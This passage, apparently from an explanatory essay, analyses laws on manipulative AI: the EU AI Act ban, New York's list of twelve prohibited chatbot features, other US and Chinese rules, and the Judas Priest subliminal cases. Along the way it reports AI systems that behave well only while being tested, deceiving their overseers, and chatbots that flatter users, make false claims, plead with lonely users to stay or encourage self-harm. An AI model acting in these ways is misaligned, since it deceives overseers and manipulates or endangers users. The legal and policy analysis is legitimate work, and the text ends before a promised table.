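The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative behaviour from its training data, or because manipulation gets it better ratings from the people who help train it. A company that rewarded a model only for changing minds could therefore be responsible for tactics that nobody there had chosen. "Merely incidental" manipulation is exempt if the provider took appropriate measures against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. The Commission doesn't explain how to tell incidental manipulation from the learned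 kind, and a company will argue that its own was incidental.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and undermining their free choice. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. The other is an AI system that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well until the test is over, which deceives the people overseeing the system rather than its users.

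The Commission says that an AI system that incidentally makes things up may fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider has warned users and added safeguards, and the system is not meant for or used in sensitive areas such as health, education or elections. Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructing a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive but less accurate. An operator who knew about this finding and gave that instruction in an election campaign would struggle to call the resulting errors incidental. A regulator would still have to prove distortion and harm.

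### Material distortion

The AI Act takes its test of distortion from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 EU law that protects consumers from misleading and aggressive selling. The directive applies the test only to purchases and other transactions. The Act uses nearly the same words but covers decisions of every kind, including how to vote or whether to keep talking to a chatbot.

Under the consumer law, a regulator only has to show that a practice was likely to affect an average consumer, meaning someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful. It doesn't have to prove that the practice changed what anyone bought, or that it affected a particular percentage of customers. The Court of Justice has ruled that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way, and in 2024 it accepted that biases can impair an average consumer's decisions.

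The European Commission recommends a similar approach for AI. A regulator should usually consider the average member of the group that a system affects. If the manipulation is so personalised that an average makes little sense, the regulator can consider a specific individual instead.

A technique distorts a decision in this sense only if it also substantially reduces the person's ability to make "informed and autonomous decisions". Changing the decision is not enough, because good advice does that too. The added word "autonomous" takes the test beyond consumer law, as Bermúdez and colleagues had proposed. When a chatbot moves average opinion by eight points, a regulator cannot tell from that result alone whether the chatbot impaired or improved people's judgement. The regulator would also need to know, for example, whether the claims were true and whether people understood the issue better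 or worse afterwards.

The Commission sets a very demanding standard for informed decisions. People should understand the available options, their risks, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. Few users could describe those effects, so on a strict reading most decisions influenced by a persuasive AI system would be uninformed. The Commission limits the ban's scope by requiring a substantial impact, but it doesn't say how large that is. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the reference to value- and opinion-formation highly subjective and expects it to be hard to apply.

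For techniques that distort behaviour unintentionally, the Commission requires sufficient signs that the effect is likely. Regulators should consider all the circumstances, "existing scientific knowledge and methods", and any information about how the system affects people in real life. This gives experiments a role they never had in the broadcast bans.

The article also covers techniques with the *objective* of distorting behaviour, but only if that behaviour is likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's example is a chatbot designed to use flashed images and inaudible signals to push people into very harmful financial decisions. The chatbot would have a forbidden objective whatever its effect, but if its techniques couldn't influence anyone, they would be unlikely to cause harm and so would fall outside the ban. In 1974 the FCC could object to subliminal messages "whether effective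 or not", but a regulator applying the AI Act has to consider whether a technique can work.

### Significant harm

The European Commission recognises physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. A regulator deciding whether harm is significant should consider how severe and lasting it is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects, and whether they are especially vulnerable. An injury, a serious illness or a suicide counts as significant harm, but bruises and temporary discomfort generally don't.

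It is less clear whether many small harms can add up to a significant one. The number of people affected and cumulative effects are both relevant, but the Commission also says effects on individuals must always be "material and significant". If an AI system tricked a million people into wasting one euro each, the total loss would be large, but the ban would probably not apply.

The ban also does not clearly protect elections. A chatbot that used invented facts to change someone's vote would have affected an important decision, but the voter might suffer no injury, distress or financial loss. The Commission says individual harms may combine with broader harm to society "in certain cases", which leaves some room for argument. The Future of Privacy Forum says using automated profiling to target voters could have a significant effect on them without causing significant harm.

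A regulator can act before the harm has happened if it is reasonably likely, taking into account whether the company could have foreseen it and took suitable steps to prevent it. Companies are not responsible for harm from outside causes that they could neither foresee nor control. For instance, a user may become depressed because of events in their private life that the company knows nothing about.

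### Persuasion that remains lawful

According to Recital 29, advertising is not manipulative in itself, and the European Commission excludes lawful persuasion from the ban. The Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims, accurate and respectful of people's ability to judge for themselves, though it may appeal to emotions as well as reason. It says persuasion serves both sides' interests, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

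Much persuasion does not fit the Commission's description of lawful persuasion. A political candidate and a voter may have opposing interests, and few advertisements explain how they are supposed to work. Many chatbots in the persuasion experiments would not fit it either, because they made false claims or concealed their purpose. That doesn't make them illegal, since the ban applies only if all its conditions are met, but their operators can't rely on the description as a defence.

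Subliminal techniques can be lawful. The Commission would allow an app to use them to teach a foreign language if users know about them and freely agree. A therapeutic chatbot could use them to help people stop smoking, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. In medical treatment, the patient or a legal representative must give explicit consent. However, the Commission doesn't mention consent in the smoking example and seems to justify the techniques by their benefits. That reasoning fits a ban based on harm better than it fits the Commission's stated aim of protecting autonomy.

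### Two cases

Suppose a streaming service uses an AI system to flash the name of an iced tea for 20 milliseconds at a time during a video advertisement, to influence what people buy without their knowing. Flashed text is the European Commission's first example of a subliminal technique. Some small experiments suggest that a thirsty viewer might respond, although later tests cast doubt on this. But the advertisement does not break Article 5(1)(a), because someone who drinks iced tea instead of water suffers no significant harm. It is still prohibited by the EU's audiovisual ban, which does not require harm. That ban would also apply if a human editor had inserted the words.

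If the advertisement were for a loan with a ruinous interest rate, the harm could easily be significant. The regulator would still have to show that the flashed words were reasonably likely to make people borrow, and there is no good evidence that a subliminal message has ever changed such an important choice. If the visible part of the advertisement lied about the interest rate, the regulator would have a much stronger case, but it would be based on deception rather than the subliminal message.

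Now suppose a lonely man talks every night to a companion chatbot. Its developer trained it to prolong conversations, and it says it is hurt whenever he tries to leave. After a year he has stopped seeing his friends and sleeps badly.

The chatbot's pleas could well count as a purposefully manipulative technique, even if he knows what they are for and no employee wrote them. It is harder to show that they distort his behaviour. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, such pleas delayed people only briefly, but those participants had used their chatbot for minutes rather than a year. The developer's records of how long users stay with and without the pleas would be better evidence of their real-life effect.

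In one of the Commission's examples, the ban applies to a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent and encourage behaviour resembling addiction, which could lead to significant harm such as suicidal behaviour. In another, the ban does not apply to an app whose humanlike design makes it more engaging but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The Commission does not say how a regulator should tell healthy attachment from unhealthy dependency. It accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly and is hard to measure.

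Causation would probably be the main dispute. The man was lonely before he downloaded the app, and the developer could argue that he would have withdrawn from his friends anyway. To answer that, the regulator would need to compare him with similar people who used a less clingy chatbot or none at all. Still, this case is much stronger than the one about flashed text, because the technique could plausibly cause serious harm.

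Lonely people might also be able to rely on Article 5(1)(b). It prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", and it does not require proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The Commission reads the last phrase as "socio-economic", which is narrower than the everyday sense of a social situation that could include loneliness. The groups that BioDiritto lists include migrants, refugees and people in extreme poverty. A lonely child could still qualify because of age, but a lonely adult would probably have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which does require proof of impairment.

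### Is the ban a revived panic?

Writing in 2022 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft, Grady called the ban a revival of the panic that Vicary started. He argued that subliminal techniques had not been shown to work, that other laws already protected consumers, and that thresholds of perception vary too much between people for a universal limit. He quoted the legal scholar Rostam Neuwirth, who supports regulation but admitted that it was hard "to point to or even conceive of" an AI system that uses subliminal techniques.

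Grady also feared that the ban would keep useful products out of Europe. He mentioned a robot whose body language seems friendly, a spa that calms its clients with AI-generated scents, and therapy that uses subliminal stimuli to help patients recover memories. He would have required companies to disclose subliminal techniques to their customers. He would have classified systems that distorted behaviour without disclosure as "high-risk", a category the AI Act permits but subjects to checks and continued monitoring.

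The experiments support Grady's doubts about subliminal stimuli, and the examples in the Guidelines show that the old fear still influences the law. His worry about useful products is less convincing. A friendly robot or a pleasant smell is very unlikely to cause significant harm, and the Commission has said it would allow an app that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Companies might still avoid such products because the law is vague and the fines are large, but Grady gives no example of one that has.

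Grady's criticism also applies to a draft that covered only subliminal techniques. The final article also covers deception and open emotional pressure, and chatbots have been shown to use both. Grady might answer that salespeople manipulate their customers too, and he did argue that AI is no different from humans in this respect. The Commission replies that AI can adapt to each person and do so on a large scale. Scale is a real difference, since one chatbot can talk to millions of people. The point about adaptation has less support, because personalised messages have so far been only slightly more persuasive than general ones.

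### Is it too narrow, or too hard to prove?

Other critics thought that the 2021 proposal would protect too few people. According to Bermúdez and colleagues, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius were among those who feared that courts would read it too narrowly to offer meaningful protection. Others, including Matija Franklin and three colleagues in a 2022 paper on mechanisms of manipulation missing from the draft, suggested changes such as dropping the term "subliminal techniques" or defining it more precisely. One mechanism that interested Franklin's group was how recommendation systems can change what users want instead of learning how to satisfy them.

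These critics agreed with Grady that hidden stimuli were a minor problem. He concluded that the EU should drop the ban, but they wanted it to cover the ways AI systems actually influence people. The EU adopted much of what they wanted, adding manipulation, deception and unintended effects to the final text.

The European Union's ban on manipulative AI leaves the problem of proof unsolved. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold for the ban as high and partly subjective. A regulator has to show that a technique was manipulative, that it substantially impaired people's decisions and that it was likely to harm them significantly, with a plausible causal link throughout. Harm from gradual changes is the hardest to prove. If a recommendation system makes someone angrier over several years, there may be no single decision that it distorted or moment when the harm became significant.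 The AI Act also relies on the idea of manipulation without defining it, which is a problem because, as Cohen observes, philosophers have no agreed theory of manipulation.

Defenders of Article 5(1)(a) can answer that a ban with such large fines should be reserved for the worst cases, and that other EU laws deal with lesser harms. The consumer directive does not require significant harm. The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using designs that deceive or manipulate their users, and data protection law requires companies to handle personal information fairly.

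This is a good answer for misleading sales tactics, but it leaves gaps. Consumer law concerns commercial transactions, so it may not help a voter who believes a false claim about a candidate. The Digital Services Act's rule applies to platforms, and a standalone companion app may not be one. The European Commission points out that the AI Act covers chatbots outside the scope of the platform rules. For some of the systems that worry people most, Article 5(1)(a) may be one of the few rules available, and it requires the most proof.

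### Fines, enforcement and the 2026 amendments

A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €700 million. In the draft that Bermúdez and colleagues discussed, the limits were €30 million and 6%. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority, which can also investigate on its own initiative.

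*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect in July 2026, left Article 5(1)(a) as it was but changed who enforces it. The Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible for most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep most other cases. For example, the AI Office would normally investigate a companion chatbot that a large AI company built on its own model, but a start-up that built one on another company's model would answer to a national regulator.

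The AI Office can demand access to a system and an explanation of how it works, order a company to keep its records, and inspect its offices. These powers could make violations easier to prove, because the company usually has the best evidence of what it trained a chatbot to do and how users responded. The Office can also accept binding promises to change a product instead of imposing a fine.

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have published a decision under Article 5(1)(a). The ban has applied for less than two years, and some member states were slow to set up the authorities that enforce the Act. It is too early to tell whether the lack of cases means that the ban deters companies, that it is too hard to use, or that few systems break it.

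The same regulation postponed most rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. If the EU had followed Grady's advice and moved undisclosed subliminal techniques into the high-risk category, companies using them would probably not have to comply with those rules yet.

It also added two prohibitions to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks these rules if it designed the system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable result and it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The regulator can look at what the system produces, whether the person consented and what safeguards the provider put in place. It does not have to prove that anyone's decision was distorted or that each case caused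 significant harm.

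## Laws that list prohibited chatbot conduct, and the limits free speech sets

New York has taken a similar approach to chatbots that talk to children. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which lists twelve things such a chatbot may not do. The state can enforce the law without showing that a chatbot bypassed a child's deliberation, distorted a decision or caused harm. A transcript of the conversation may be enough, as a recording was under the broadcast bans. But lawmakers who list conduct have to work out in advance which conduct matters, and in the United States they may also have to justify restricting what a chatbot can say.

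### New York's twelve features

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) calls the prohibited conduct "unsafe AI companion features". A chatbot has one of these features if, at any point in a conversation, it does any of the following:

1. suggests that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or feels human emotions
2. states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
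3. presents something as its personal opinion or makes an emotional appeal, even if the user asked for it
4. flatters the user or is sycophantic
5. raises the subject of the user's emotions without being prompted
6. uses health or personal information that the user gave it more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
7. deceives minors about being a machine without feelings
8. simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general has identified in regulations
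9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug or alcohol abuse
10. encourages the user to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from other people or avoid seeking help
11. puts keeping the user engaged ahead of its own safety guardrails
12. produces sexually explicit material

The law prohibits companies from offering these features to anyone in New York they know to be under 18, or to anyone whose age they have not checked. It applies to any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This seems to include general-purpose assistants, although Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling that settles the point. Customer service bots and research tools are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics, so a research tool that can also discuss football has to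 comply. Tools that a business uses internally are exempt.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. Users cannot sue under the signed law, though Bot Mutiny reports that the original bill would have let them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its text and Levy's (2026) Associated Press story, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Bot Mutiny found one report that gave 1 June instead, and warns that a memo filed with the governor's approval might change the date.

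An earlier version of the bill would also have barred chatbots from using first-person pronouns. The Business Council, a business lobby group, objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) A.10379A (Bores)* (2026) that a shopping assistant could no longer say "I found three options for you". The signed law does not include this rule.

### California, Texas and China

Legislators in 37 US states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*. California already had a law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. Companies must tell users they are talking to an AI if users might otherwise be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Injured people can sue (Future of Privacy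 Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*). But the chatbot can still flatter or plead between reminders, and in experiments, telling people they are talking to an AI has done little to reduce its influence.

In September 2026 California added SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The law also addresses emotional manipulation, but it generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, backed by risk assessments and independent audits (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). A company in California can therefore defend itself by showing that it took care, while New York's law offers no comparable defence.

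The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, covers much less conduct. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. An earlier Texas bill borrowed the EU's wording on subliminal and manipulative techniques, but the final law dropped it.

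Requiring intent makes the Texas law very narrow. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager because its training rewarded it for agreeing with users, the company probably hasn't broken the law, since nobody intended that result. In New York, the same reply to a user known to be a minor would be prohibited whatever the company intended.

China's internet regulator combined specific and general prohibitions in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. Providers could not let their chatbots encourage suicide or obstruct users who wanted to leave, and had to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft also prohibited "emotional manipulation" and emotional traps that lead people into unreasonable decisions. Unlike New York's law, these rules protected adults as well as children. An official could check a transcript to see whether a chatbot had obstructed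 someone's exit, but would have to decide what manipulation is to apply the more general rules, as in the EU. A government that can restrict what chatbots say can also use that power against its critics, and the draft's list of forbidden content included rumours and anything that harms national honour.

### Flattery, opinions and memory

New York's law prohibits flattery but does not define it. In an example Brinsa takes from the Future of Privacy Forum, a child tells a chatbot about being bullied and it replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The Forum thinks this could be encouragement or prohibited flattery. The reply might also break the rule against suggesting that the chatbot has feelings, since pride is an emotion.

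A reasonable test would be whether the praise depends on what the child did. An investigator could submit a good essay and a poor one and see whether the chatbot praises both equally. A California bill, as described by the State Assembly, instead defines "sycophantic" partly by a chatbot's main purpose in validating what a user wants. A transcript doesn't always reveal that purpose, but the company's records might. Since New York's law includes neither test, a cautious company might stop its chatbot from praising children at all.

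Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The law is also unclear on whether one unexpected reply is a violation. The words "at any point" suggest that it is, and no company can guarantee that a language model will never produce such a reply. If a court counted each reply as a separate violation, a company could owe $25 million for a thousand compliments.

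The rule on opinions depends largely on phrasing. If a pupil asks about a draft essay, the rule may prohibit "I think your second paragraph is weak" but probably allows "Your second paragraph gives no evidence." The advice is much the same, so a company could comply by changing the wording, as Network Ten could by adding a frame. Complying seems harder if a pupil asks the chatbot to speak as Macbeth, a fictional human with strong emotions.

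The rule on memory could make a chatbot less safe. In another of the Future of Privacy Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The rule might prevent the chatbot from using what the child said earlier to give a warning. The law presumably restricts memory because remembering personal details can make a chatbot seem like a friend, but the restriction applies even when the company has a good reason to use the information.

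### Adults who do not prove their age

An adult in New York who refuses an age check will get the version of the chatbot meant for children. Companies can take users' word about their age only when the users say they are minors. A company must offer more than one method of checking age, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. The company must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires keeping it.

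Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, points out that companies could avoid the checks by removing the restricted features for everyone in the state. Many adults would not miss flattery in a chatbot they use for spreadsheets, but someone who relies on a chatbot to remember the details of a long illness would lose more. Some people who want to discuss sex or politics may also be unwilling to identify themselves, even if the company promises to delete the information.

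Once an adult passes the check, this law allows a company to offer them every feature on the list. It therefore does not protect a lonely man whose companion chatbot pleads with him every night to stay, though other laws might. It may also fail to protect a 16-year-old who gets past a permitted check, since the restrictions for minors apply only when the company actually knows a user is under 18.

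### Conduct that is not on the list

New York's list omits some of the most effective techniques. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the message that kept people talking longest was "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." This message doesn't mention hurt feelings or claim that the chatbot is a friend. The engagement rule doesn't clearly cover it either, because that rule applies only when keeping the user engaged takes priority over the chatbot's safety guardrails.

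The list also doesn't mention secret instructions to promote a product, and it covers false claims only when they concern the chatbot's own nature. Large numbers of factual claims, some of them false, have changed political opinions more than emotional tactics have. A chatbot could give a 17-year-old dozens of invented statistics about an election without clearly doing any of the twelve things on the list.

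The attorney general can prohibit more features by regulation, but only if they simulate companionship or deceive minors. The law's broad definition of deception covers any output with a "capacity or tendency" to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones, whereas the EU usually considers the average member of the affected group. A hidden sales instruction might therefore count as deceptive, but a chatbot's honest promise to say one more thing probably would not.

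A list of prohibited conduct works best for statements that are objectionable in almost any conversation, such as telling a child to keep a chatbot secret from adults. It works badly for praise, opinions and questions about feelings, because whether these are manipulative depends on the circumstances. The EU's general ban can account for circumstances, but it requires regulators to prove much more.

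### The Judas Priest case

American courts have considered whether the Constitution protects hidden messages. On 23 December 1985, in Sparks, Nevada, 18-year-old Raymond Belknap and 20-year-old James Vance shot themselves after spending the afternoon drinking beer, smoking marijuana and listening to *Stained Class*, an album by the British heavy metal band Judas Priest. Belknap died immediately. Vance survived with severe facial injuries and died about three years later.

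Their families sued the band and CBS Records, claiming that one song contained seven subliminal commands to "Do it", according to The Village Voice's *The Sad, Strange Tale of Judas Priest* (2020). The Belknaps sought $1.2 million and the Vances $5 million, according to Ultimate Classic Rock's *The Day Judas Priest Went on Trial for Subliminal Lyrics*.

The families had a legal reason to focus on hidden words. Time's *Did The Music Say Do It?* reported that the judge, Jerry Carr Whitehead, had ruled that the First Amendment protected the songs' overt messages, which left only the alleged subliminal messages at issue. The defendants' lawyer told Time that the subliminal argument was "simply a vehicle" for a case that would otherwise have conflicted with the First Amendment.

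In 1989, before the trial, Whitehead ruled that subliminal messages have no First Amendment protection. *Do Ozzy Osbourne and Judas Priest Contribute to the Market Place* (Fitzer, 1991) describes several reasons he gave. He argued that free speech is valuable because it lets people exchange ideas, govern themselves and develop as individuals, and that a hidden message serves none of these purposes because listeners can't evaluate or reject something they don't know they have heard.

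Whitehead also thought people had a right to avoid unwanted speech. The Supreme Court had allowed one city to restrict loudspeaker trucks, and another to refuse political advertisements on its buses, where passengers could not easily escape them. He concluded that listeners' privacy outweighed the speaker's rights only because listeners can't avoid a subliminal message at all.

The families still had to prove that the messages caused the shootings. Wilson Bryan Key, who had found the word "sex" in the ice cubes, testified for them at the trial in 1990. Whitehead found that the supposed words were an accidental combination of sounds on the recording. *Are subliminal messages legal?* quotes his conclusion that the research did not show that subliminal stimuli could "precipitate conduct of this magnitude". The strongest evidence showed "no behavioral effects other than anxiety, distress or tension".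 Fitzer says a jury decided causation, but Whitehead heard the case without one.

Losing free-speech protection therefore did not harm the band. Fitzer expected the ruling to have little effect on record companies because future plaintiffs would find it just as hard to prove that a hidden message had caused an injury.

In a similar case in Georgia, *Waller v. Osbourne*, federal judge Fitzpatrick (1991) had to decide what counts as subliminal. Michael Waller had shot himself in 1986, and his parents blamed audible lyrics in Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution". They later changed their complaint to call the same lyrics subliminal. Fitzpatrick thought that a subliminal message deserved "little, if any" protection and compared it to misleading advertising. But both of the parents' experts could hear the words. Fitzpatrick held that audible words are not subliminal, even if listeners can't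 make them out, and the parents lost.

Neither decision settles the law for other courts. Whitehead was a state trial judge, and Fitzpatrick's remark about protection did not affect the result, because he found no subliminal message.

### Does this reasoning apply to a chatbot?

A chatbot's words are easy to read, and the user can reject them, argue with them or close the app. Neither of Whitehead's main reasons for denying free-speech protection therefore applies, and the words are not subliminal by Fitzpatrick's definition. An American court is unlikely to deny protection to a chatbot's methods because they are subliminal in the broad sense that Bermúdez and colleagues propose. The FCC's 1974 notice also gives little support for restricting chatbots, because it applied to licensed broadcasters, who have weaker free-speech rights than publishers.

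A lawyer could argue that users can't evaluate a purpose they don't know about. If a chatbot secretly earns commission on the products it recommends, users can read every word without knowing an important reason to doubt it. Deception would be the stronger basis for regulating this, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, even when people consciously perceive the message. The same argument would support a rule against chatbots claiming to be human in order to sell something, but not a general ban on false political claims, many of which the First Amendment protects.

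Someone might also argue that a child who has become attached to a chatbot can't really leave. Whitehead's test was whether avoiding a message was "impossible or impractical", and severe dependence might make avoiding the chatbot's messages impractical. But the companion experiments provide little support for this argument, because the pleas delayed most people only briefly and the participants were adults.

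It is unclear whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a 14-year-old boy's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the question. Companies can argue that people have a right to receive information and that developers, much like editors, make choices about what their systems output.

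If the replies are speech, the usual test for incitement is very hard to meet, because the speaker must intend to produce imminent lawless action and the words must be likely to produce it. Osbourne's song fell well short of this test, because presenting suicide as an option does not urge anyone to commit it immediately. A chatbot that tells a particular teenager to act tonight comes much closer to meeting it, but intent would still be difficult to prove. The Texas law also requires intent, which makes it easier to defend against a constitutional challenge but less useful against accidental harm.

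### Proof of harm to minors

Governments can restrict some speech to minors that adults have a right to receive, but the proof they need depends on the subject of the speech. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling sexual magazines to people under 17. The Court required only that legislators could rationally think the magazines were harmful, not that they had scientific proof.

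The court demanded much more in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which concerned California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. When a state restricts protected speech because of its content, it must normally prove that the restriction serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. Studies had found a correlation between violent games and aggression, but the court struck down the ban because California had not shown that the games caused harm, and because the reported effects were small and no different from those of violent cartoons.

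New York's rule on sexual material is the most likely to need only the weaker kind of proof. In 2025 the Supreme Court also upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check users' ages, even though the checks burden adults. That decision gives less support to age checks for chatbots that offer opinions or compliments, since states have no established power to keep opinions or compliments from children.

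A court might want evidence that flattery and simulated emotion cause serious harm to minors. The experiments on companion chatbots and AI advisers don't show that flattery harms a child. Longer studies of real young users would be more relevant, though researchers can't ethically assign children to a chatbot they expect to be harmful.

*New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hochul cited the case of Adam Raine, a boy from California who had confided in ChatGPT before he killed himself at 16. Raine's parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him, and they are suing its maker, OpenAI. His death is a powerful argument for the rule on suicide, but a much weaker one for restricting opinions or compliments. Even the rule on suicide could face a challenge. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down part of a criminal law that prohibited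 encouraging or advising suicide, while allowing the state to punish people who assist it. New York has a stronger case than Minnesota did, because its rule protects minors.

New York can argue that its law regulates product design rather than speech, and the law refers to "design features". But the law identifies most of these features by the "outputs" they generate, which are usually words. The rule on remembering personal information looks more like ordinary product regulation because it restricts how a company uses data.

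Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law's vague language raises First Amendment concerns and could force companies to restrict tutoring tools and homework help. Vagueness matters legally because companies that can't tell what is forbidden may suppress lawful speech to be safe. The law has a severability clause, so if a court struck down the rule on flattery, the rules on self-harm and secrecy could remain in force.

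## What evidence should be required before a technique is banned

The FCC needed no proof that subliminal messages worked, while the EU's AI Act requires proof of distorted decisions and likely serious harm. The standard matters most when nobody knows whether a technique works. If the government has the burden of proof, companies can use the technique until someone shows that it is harmful, whereas companies that have the burden must first show that it is safe. People who accept the same experiments can still disagree about banning AI persuasion, because they disagree about who should have the burden of proof when the experiments are inconclusive.

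### The case for waiting for evidence

Grady, who called the AI Act's ban a revival of the 1957 panic, writes that it "makes little sense to prohibit something that is so poorly understood". The argument for putting evidence first runs as follows:

1. A ban has costs, because it also stops harmless and useful things.
2. Public fear is a poor guide to how dangerous a technique is.
3. So lawmakers should prohibit a technique only when there is good evidence that it works and does harm.

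The events of the 1950s support the second premise well. Vicary's sales figures alarmed newspapers and members of Congress although nobody had checked them, and he later disowned them. These events give little support to the first premise, because hardly anyone wanted to do what the broadcast bans prohibited.

A ban on AI techniques might block more useful products than a ban on flashed words would. Grady's hypothetical examples include a smartwatch that uses motivational images to make people exercise longer and an earpiece that steadies a meditating person's sense of movement. If the ban covered manipulation in vague terms, it could affect far more products, including tutoring tools and health advice.

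Evidence can also take too long to arrive. Vicary's admission came almost five years after his press conference. AI companies replace their models much faster, so a regulator might finish a careful study of a chatbot after people had stopped using it. Grady's proposed disclosure rule would give the public some protection in the meantime. He accepts that it would not always work, for instance when disclosure would spoil an immersive experience or when a company can't easily control who encounters the technique.

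### The case for precaution

According to the precautionary principle, governments may act against a serious possible harm before they have full scientific proof of it. The EU's 2025 code of practice for the most capable general-purpose AI models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, endorses this principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. Applied to a ban, the argument is:

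1. The technique might cause great harm.
2. Good evidence may arrive only after the harm has happened.
3. The technique has little legitimate value, so a mistaken ban would cost little.
4. So lawmakers should ban it now.

In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the law lecturer Tegan Cohen defends the first premise for AI. Like the European Commission, she argues that AI can adapt to each person on a large scale. She adds that people can warn each other about a trick everyone sees, such as pricing goods at $9.99, but can't easily do so when each person gets a different message.

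Personalisation has added very little to AI persuasion so far. The point about warnings is stronger because it is about how hard a technique is to detect, regardless of how large its effect is.

One objection to banning a technique because of the harm it might do is that people can imagine great harm from almost anything, such as Huxley's dictator with subliminal projectors or a chatbot that decides every election. A ban can also do harm, because the methods one chatbot uses to spread a conspiracy theory may be the same ones another uses to talk people out of it.

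The third premise answers much of this objection by limiting precautionary bans to techniques that hardly anyone has a good reason to use. Political argument by chatbot is not one of them. Without this limit, precaution could also justify banning political speeches.

Lawmakers could also impose a temporary ban, as Representative Dawson wanted in 1957. But in a resolution that year, American broadcasters told stations not to use or experiment with the subliminal process, which made it harder to learn whether it worked. A temporary ban should exempt research, or it may prevent the studies that would show whether to lift it.

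### The case that hidden influence is wrong even if it fails

A third argument needs no evidence about effects:

1. People are entitled to weigh the reasons for their own choices.
2. Someone who hides an influence to get around that weighing is trying to deprive them of this.
3. It is wrong to try to do this to people, even without success.
4. So the government may prohibit the attempt without showing that it works.

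Cohen, who defines manipulation much as Susser and colleagues do, thinks it is undesirable even when the manipulator means well, because the target gets no chance to consider the manipulator's aims. For example, a government can put frightening pictures on cigarette packets, since smokers can see what it wants. If it instead flashed pictures of cancerous lungs for a millisecond during a film, its aim would be the same, but viewers could not know about the attempt. Cohen accepts that concern for people's welfare might occasionally justify manipulation.

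The EU's audiovisual ban and the FCC's 1974 notice fit this argument, since neither requires proof of an effect.

Some attempts to influence people seem too hopeless to prohibit. If an insurance salesman sticks pins in a doll to make his neighbour buy a policy, he has bad intentions, but few people would want a law against it. The case for banning flashed words is different, even if they have no effect. The salesman has done nothing to his neighbour, but a broadcaster who hides a message in a programme has misused the attention of people who chose to watch something else, and they could reasonably resent that.

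Many wrongs are legal, including most lies between friends. Cohen thinks it would be fanciful to try to eliminate manipulation from society, but she argues for regulating AI because AI increases the threat of manipulation. Her case against manipulation doesn't need evidence, but her case for regulation does, because it depends on what AI can do.

The argument is also of little use to people worried mainly about chatbots, because it applies best to words flashed on a screen and does not clearly cover openly made arguments that rely on false statistics.

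### Comparing the harm with the cost of a ban

A simple calculation shows why different techniques may need different amounts of evidence. Let *p* be the chance that a technique works well enough to do harm, *H* the harm it would then do, and *V* the value of the lawful uses that a ban would prevent. The ban pays when:

*p* × *H* > *V*

Dividing both sides by *H* gives the break-even chance, *V* / *H*. The ban pays only if *p* is higher than this. All the figures in this table are invented, and the amounts are per year:

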